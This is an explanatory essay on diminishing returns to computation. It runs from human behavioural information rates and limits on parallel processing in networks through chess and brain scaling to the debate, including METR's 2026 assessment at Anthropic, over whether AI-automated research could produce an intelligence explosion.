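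### Ten bits a second

When people have longer to think, they seem to take their steps one at a time. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how much information human behaviour carries in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question. They counted the different actions a person could take in a given time, weighted them by likelihood, and ignored differences that don't matter to the task.

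An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard a key is struck doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The rate of perception can be estimated from people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second.

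| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

So 10 bits a second is a rough middle value, and the estimates differ by a factor of ten. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an older estimate of at most 40 bits a second for conscious processing. All of these rates are tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second, and the ratio of sensory to behavioural information rates at about 100 million.

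The main objection is that the estimate leaves out a lot of what a person does. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly argues that choosing the next turn of a Rubik's cube takes little information, while carrying it out involves grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, none of which the measure counts separately. A person might also have a faster internal stream of plans that never reaches the hands or the voice. Zheng and Meister consider this an illusion and predict that even a brain implant would communicate at about 10 bits a second. Jiang leaves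 open whether such a stream exists.

Zheng and Meister also discuss whether the brain takes in much more without noticing. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Narrowing the range of angles a kitten sees from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only about two bits, even if the brain adapts perfectly. This calculation is fair for stripes, but it is weak evidence about what a person picks up from years of watching faces, cloth and running water, which nobody has measured.

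The estimate is therefore a sound measure of deliberate choices, but it doesn't measure the brain's total work. Deliberate choices matter here because the case for parallelism is about planning and solving problems. If people examined many possible plans at once, their deliberate choices should reflect it. Yet studies of chess find that even grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. People who have to do two tasks in quick succession delay the second one, and people at a noisy party follow one conversation and miss the rest. The brain does a lot in parallel within each step, such as recognising the position on the board, but it doesn't run through the possible games in parallel.

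A shortage of neurons can't easily explain why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions, and an image-recognition network with 650,000 units. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that handles planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can fly, find food and court a mate. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for the limit is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". Even a thousand parallel thoughts, at 10 bits a second each, would leave behaviour 100,000 times slower than the senses.

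### Why networks can't do many tasks at once

One candidate explanation is that tasks get in each other's way when they use the same parts of the brain. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, worked out how severe this interference should be. They treat a task as a link from one set of inputs, such as colours, to one set of outputs, such as spoken words. Two tasks interfere in any of these cases:

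- They share an input set.
- They share an output set. Reading a word aloud and naming the colour of its ink both need the voice.
- A third task links the input of one to the output of the other. Someone might try to name a colour aloud while pressing a button that matches a written word. The two tasks share nothing, but seeing the word also triggers the habit of reading it aloud, which gets in the way of naming the colour.

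The most tasks a network can do at once is then the size of the largest group in which no two tasks interfere. To test this, Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each. For each network, they predicted this number from which tasks shared internal activity patterns, then counted how many tasks the network could perform at once with over 90 percent accuracy. The predictions and counts agreed almost perfectly.

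The rules severely limit how many tasks a flexible network can do at once. Suppose a network has ten input sets and ten output sets. If each input connects to just one output, the network can do ten tasks, all at the same time. If every input connects to every output, it can do a hundred tasks, but only one at a time, because any two that don't share an input or an output are linked by a third task. Giving each of the hundred tasks its own inputs and outputs would avoid this, but then nothing the network learned for one task would help with another.

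A network that shares representations between tasks can learn new tasks quickly from old ones, but it needs separate representations to do several tasks at the same time. Making the network larger doesn't remove this trade-off. Petri and colleagues found that the maximum number of tasks a network can do at once grows in proportion to its size, but that the number it can do on average when the tasks aren't chosen to suit it grows far more slowly.

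On this account, people attend to one thing at a time to keep shared circuits from mixing up their signals, and adding neurons would do little to change this. The account fits with people being able to walk and talk at once but not plan a shopping list while doing long multiplication. The evidence is still indirect. The trained networks were tiny and passed signals in one direction, whereas the brain has many feedback loops, and it is far harder to measure which tasks share circuits in a living brain than in a simulation.

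## Whether a speedup changes diminishing returns

Parallel hardware comes close to its full speedup when tasks don't interfere and steps don't have to wait for one another. How much the speedup improves results depends on how performance grows with computation. For most known methods, performance grows more and more slowly as computation increases. According to the rebuttal, a speedup doesn't change this pattern.

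### Two curves

Performance often grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, *C*:

performance = *A* + *B* × log *C*

*A* and *B* are constants and the logarithm has base 10, so each tenfold increase in *C* adds *B* points. Hardware that is *p* times faster performs *pC* operations in the same time. Since log(*pC*) = log *p* + log *C*, the speedup adds *B* × log *p* points whatever the value of *C*. If *B* is 10, a thousandfold speedup adds 30 points to a weak program and the same to a strong one. Adding another 30 points would take another thousandfold speedup, or a millionfold speedup in all.

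In other cases the error falls as a power of *C*:

error = *k* × *C* to the power −*a*

A *p*-fold speedup then multiplies the error by *p* to the power −*a*, whatever the error was before. In a 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured an exponent *a* of about 0.05 for the prediction error of language models. With that exponent, a thousandfold speedup multiplies the error by 0.71. The table compares this exponent with *a* = 0.5, the square-root rule for averaging independent noise.

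| Speedup | Points added, logarithmic curve, *B* = 10 | Error left, *a* = 0.5 | Error left, *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 71% |
| 1 million | 60 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 90 | 0.003% | 35% |

On both curves, a faster machine starts from a better position but has the same diminishing returns as a slower one. Doubling the running time adds about 3 points on the logarithmic curve and cuts the error by about 3 percent when *a* = 0.05, whether the machine performs a billion operations a second or a billion billion.

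The curve is logarithmic because the operations needed for the search grow exponentially with the number of variables, so a given speedup adds a fixed number of variables to the largest search a machine can finish. But diminishing returns don't show that a problem needs exponentially many operations. With a method that takes *n*² operations, the largest solvable *n* still grows only as the square root of *C*, the number of operations available.

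### Chess

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. A program looks ahead by trying its moves, the replies to them, and so on. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method, skips moves that can't affect the choice. At best, it reduces the 35 moves to about six, their square root, so each further half-move (one player's turn) takes about six times as much computation as the last. Since 6⁴ is about 1,300, a thousandfold speedup adds just under four half-moves, whether the program was looking six ahead or sixteen. If better pruning reduced the factor from six to two, the same speedup would add ten.

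Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten drew a general lesson from chess in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In his graph, the best programs' Elo ratings rise in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing power doubled roughly every 18 months, and Felten says algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate.

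If hardware and algorithms together doubled the effective computation every nine months, each doubling was worth about 38 Elo points. If the improvement came from hardware alone, each doubling was worth 75. AlphaGo gained 250 points from 22 times as many chips, or 56 per doubling. At these rates a thousandfold speedup would add roughly 375 to 750 points, enough for a program to score 90 to 99 percent against its slower version.

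The line can't stay straight forever, because every position has a best move and no program can do better than perfect play. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten estimates how close programs had come to that limit. A program that makes one mistake every two games plays about half its games perfectly, so it scores at least a quarter of the points against a perfect opponent. That puts it at most 200 Elo points behind. Research by Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would rate about 3600, when the best programs rated 3400 to 3500. Near that ceiling, a speedup must add less than the logarithmic rule predicts.

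In 2022, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT found that steady gains in performance took exponentially growing computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

### Machines that design machines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Felten considers the possibility that designing machines is like playing chess, so that a machine's skill at design grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to that skill, then after time *T* its intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Going from *T* = 100 to *T* = 1,000 would multiply it by about 15, compared with 10 for linear growth. Felten says nobody knows whether design is like chess, but finds it very plausible.

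Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, had made a similar argument in two guest posts on the writer Charlie Stross's blog. In February 2014, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) offered "a slight rebuttal". Naam's example was chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take on the order of *N*² operations for a molecule of size *N*. A trillion times more computing lets an *N*² method handle molecules a million times larger. Some accurate methods take *N*⁷ operations, so the same increase lets them handle molecules only about 50 times larger.

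Naam then supposed that designing a mind of intelligence *N* is also an *N*² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. In a later post, he assumed that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If each generation starts from scratch and has the same amount of time, the next two minds have intelligence 2.83 and 3.36, and later ones approach a ceiling of 4.

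The ceiling depends on starting from scratch. Suppose instead that research accumulates. Let *R* be the total research done so far, and suppose that an AI's ability to do more research is *R*ʳ. Then

growth of *R* per unit of time = *R*ʳ

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and there is an explosion. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, though growth never stops. Naam's *N*² corresponds to *r* = ½, which makes intelligence grow linearly with time and removes the ceiling. Felten's case replaces *R*ʳ with log *R*, which grows more slowly than any positive power of *R*.

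A fixed speedup multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by *p*. Everything then happens *p* times sooner, but *r* stays the same, so a speedup can't turn a process that slows down into one that explodes.

The dispute about self-improving AI is therefore largely about *r*. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the wider family of such arguments relies on unsupported assumptions about growth.

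### Gwern's reply

The essayist who writes as Gwern published the most detailed answer to Naam. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, first spells out the argument that complexity theory limits what AI can achieve:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard.
2. Anyone can solve hard tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than the others.
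4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.

It follows that even very capable AIs would change little. Naam needs only a weaker conclusion. He told Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* that he is sure smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but thinks they are much harder to build than enthusiasts believe.

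Gwern disputes premise 1, pointing out that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. Real tasks often have structure, allow approximate answers or can be replaced by easier ones. For example, warehouse operators can put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their location. Programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. These examples refute premise 1 as a general claim, and premise 2 for tasks with structure that a method can use.

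Each further gain in quality still takes more computation when the method is approximate. Gwern concedes that the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation, and proving that the 85,900-point tour was the shortest took about 136 years of processor time.

The reply to premise 3 is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, which can be decisive. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* describes the run as about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on their own) working for 88 hours. One agent would have needed a century to do the same work. This reply defeats premise 3 for polynomial problems but not for exhaustive search, where a millionfold speedup lets a search handle only about 20 more yes/no variables.

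Gwern also objects that Naam's model holds computing resources fixed, while a capable agent can acquire more. This is another reason to doubt the ceiling, but an agent on a logarithmic curve has to keep multiplying its resources to improve at a steady rate, so its intelligence is still limited by how much computing it can acquire.

Premise 4 fails in contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had peaked at 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of 94 percent in a single game and, ignoring draws, a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. At AlphaGo's 56 points per doubling, a speedup of a few hundredfold would produce that gap. So a program can win nearly every match despite steeply diminishing returns, though a rival who buys the same hardware cancels the advantage. Without competition, as in weather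 forecasting, slightly better performance may be worth only slightly more.

Compounding weakens premise 5. If a task takes 100 steps and each has a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, the task succeeds 37 percent of the time. A thousandfold speedup with *a* = 0.05 lowers the chance of a fatal mistake per step to 0.71 percent and raises the success rate to 49 percent. Profits can also pay for more hardware, which brings more profits. But this reinvestment leads to accelerating growth only if its returns don't shrink too fast, and Gwern doesn't estimate how fast they shrink.

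Gwern's replies therefore show that diminishing returns need not have small consequences. They don't refute diminishing returns or show that *r* is at least 1, and an *r* below 1 is all Naam needs to rule out an explosion.

### Larger brains

Gwern accepts that brains have diminishing returns too. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. The mouse has 284 times as many neurons as the fly, but it would be hard to argue that it is 284 times as intelligent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, generalizes such comparisons into a law that each significant increase in capability takes an exponential increase in resources. But nobody has a scale of capability that shows the step from worm to insect equals the step from insect to mammal, so the law depends on which steps the post counts as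 equal.

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues reported testing self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, for example by seeing whether an animal reached around a transparent barrier to get food instead of bumping into it. Species with larger brains did better. In 2016, however, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, did as well on the barrier task as great apes. Ravens pack their neurons densely, but they still have far fewer than apes. Both groups got nearly everything right, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference between them.

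Among people, brain volume is only weakly related to IQ. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24. A brain about 10 percent larger than average is associated with an IQ about 3.6 points higher, and differences in volume account for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. Better nutrition or health in childhood could raise both brain volume and IQ, so the effect of extra neurons alone may be even smaller.

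*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, another LessWrong post, estimates that the range of human IQ, about 45 points either side of the average, corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in the computation used to train an AI. Healthy adult brains differ in size by a factor of two at most. If the estimate is even roughly right, most IQ differences between people come from something other than the amount of hardware. The estimate assumes that brains and language models lie on the same curve, which nobody has shown.

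The energy a larger brain uses is easier to measure than the benefits it brings. According to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, across species of very different sizes. Doubling the number of neurons in a human brain would take another 500 kilocalories a day, about a fifth of what an adult eats. So energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the benefit probably grows more slowly.

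Wiring takes up a growing share of space as brains get larger. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in 2000 and found that the volume of white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, grows as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, where most of the synapses are. Ten times as much grey matter comes with 17 times as much white matter.

Delay is another problem for larger brains. In a brain twice as wide, with eight times the volume, signals between distant regions travel twice as far. An insulated fibre carries signals at a speed roughly proportional to its thickness, so fibres must be twice as thick to keep the delay the same. Each fibre then has four times the cross-section and twice the length, so it takes up eight times the volume. The larger brain therefore has room for no more of these fibres than the smaller one, although it may have eight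 times as many neurons. It must either let signals arrive later or leave a larger share of its neurons without fast long-distance connections.

These drawbacks didn't stop brains from growing. Elephants have over 250 billion neurons, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Gwern argues that humans remade the planet in spite of diminishing returns. This is a fair objection to premise 5, but it overstates the role of neurons. Human brains have been about their present size for at least 200,000 years, yet people reached the Moon only in the last century. In the meantime, the population and its accumulated knowledge grew.

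### Computing power that grows every year

Companies can multiply their computing power far faster than evolution could enlarge brains. If *C* grows by a factor of *g* each year, starting from *C*₀, then after *t* years

performance = *A* + *B* × log *C*₀ + *t* × *B* × log *g*

When returns to computing power are logarithmic and computing power grows exponentially, performance rises by the same amount every year. Felten's chess graph shows this pattern.

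Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167, which is 17 points more than GPT-5, released 13 months earlier.

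If training computation were the only cause of the gains, each tenfold increase would add 20 to 25 points. A one-time thousandfold speedup would add 60 to 75 points, and future models would arrive four to five years sooner. After that, progress would continue at its earlier pace, but only as long as companies kept multiplying their computing power.

Progress has accelerated on some measures of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. On three of them the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models had jumped ahead and were improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code, showed no acceleration.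 The three that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Several changes arrived within the same few months, including more computation per answer and more training by trial and error, so the fits can't separate their effects.

### More computation or better methods

Some of the progress in language models also comes from better algorithms rather than speedups. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The computation used grew four- to fivefold a year, so hardware and spending would account for about 60 percent of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

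Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues questioned this division in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small experiments, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from switching from recurrent networks to transformers. The error of transformers falls with a steeper exponent as computation increases, so their advantage grows with scale.

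Hardware alone can't change the exponent *a*, but a new method could. If one raised *a* from 0.05 to 0.06, halving the error would take about 100,000 times as much computation instead of a million times as much. Parallelism helped to change the curve indirectly, by making transformers practical to train.

By late 2026 the dispute was about whether AI itself had become a cause of progress. From August to October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic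 using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which is less than 40 percent of current progress. Other causes, including growing computation, still produce the rest.

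The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR also said the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

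Some critics attribute the gains to spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, observes that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a company can spend more on experiments and on running AI assistants without growing its training runs any faster.

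A similar question came up earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the previous trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the jump might come from an unusually large increase in training computation that the company couldn't sustain. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a rough estimate of 10²⁷ operations for Mythos, which would be roughly on the industry's long-term trend but might be above Anthropic's own. Both are guesses, since no figures have been published.

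Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Why an index can't show diminishing returns

A steady 15 points a year might seem to show that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of computation. But the points come from a formula that somebody chose. Epoch AI's combined mathematics index, in the same 2026 study, uses a standard one. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

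1 / (1 + e to the power −*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* here measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference *θ* − *b* matters. Now define a new ability score, e to the power *θ*, and rescale the difficulties in the same way. The ratio of the new numbers predicts exactly the same answers as the difference between the old ones, so no test result can favour one scale over the other. Where the old score rises by a fixed amount each year, the new one multiplies by a fixed factor.

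Felten faced this objection about chess and conceded the mathematics. A rise of 50 Elo points a year for 30 years is 1,500 points, which is equivalent to a 5,600-fold increase in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. He defended Elo as the more natural scale because chess federations use it to divide human players into evenly spaced classes. That is a reason to prefer Elo, but it isn't evidence about how hard the next improvement will be.

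The same progress can even show increasing returns if it is measured by task length. Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on the Capabilities Index correspond to about one doubling of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. By this rule, fifteen points a year is an eightfold increase in task length, while training computation grows four- to fivefold. Task length therefore grows faster than computation, although the score in points grows only with the logarithm of computation.

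Measuring in units that people care about avoids the problem, though such data are harder to collect. Felten suggests error rates for tasks such as recognising images. The few figures available for research look worse than the index. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, Naam converted index scores into task lengths and got about four hours for one of OpenAI's recent models at an 80 percent success rate. On OpenAI's own research tasks, its models reached 80 percent only on work that takes a person about 15 minutes. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that research is harder for models than checkable test questions are. Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself.

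His later post on AI agents has figures for both input and output. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the number of experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and a further thousandfold increase in tokens would roughly double the number of experiments. But one pair of figures can't show whether the relationship is a power law, and the supply of chips, which more tokens wouldn't increase, may have limited the experiments.
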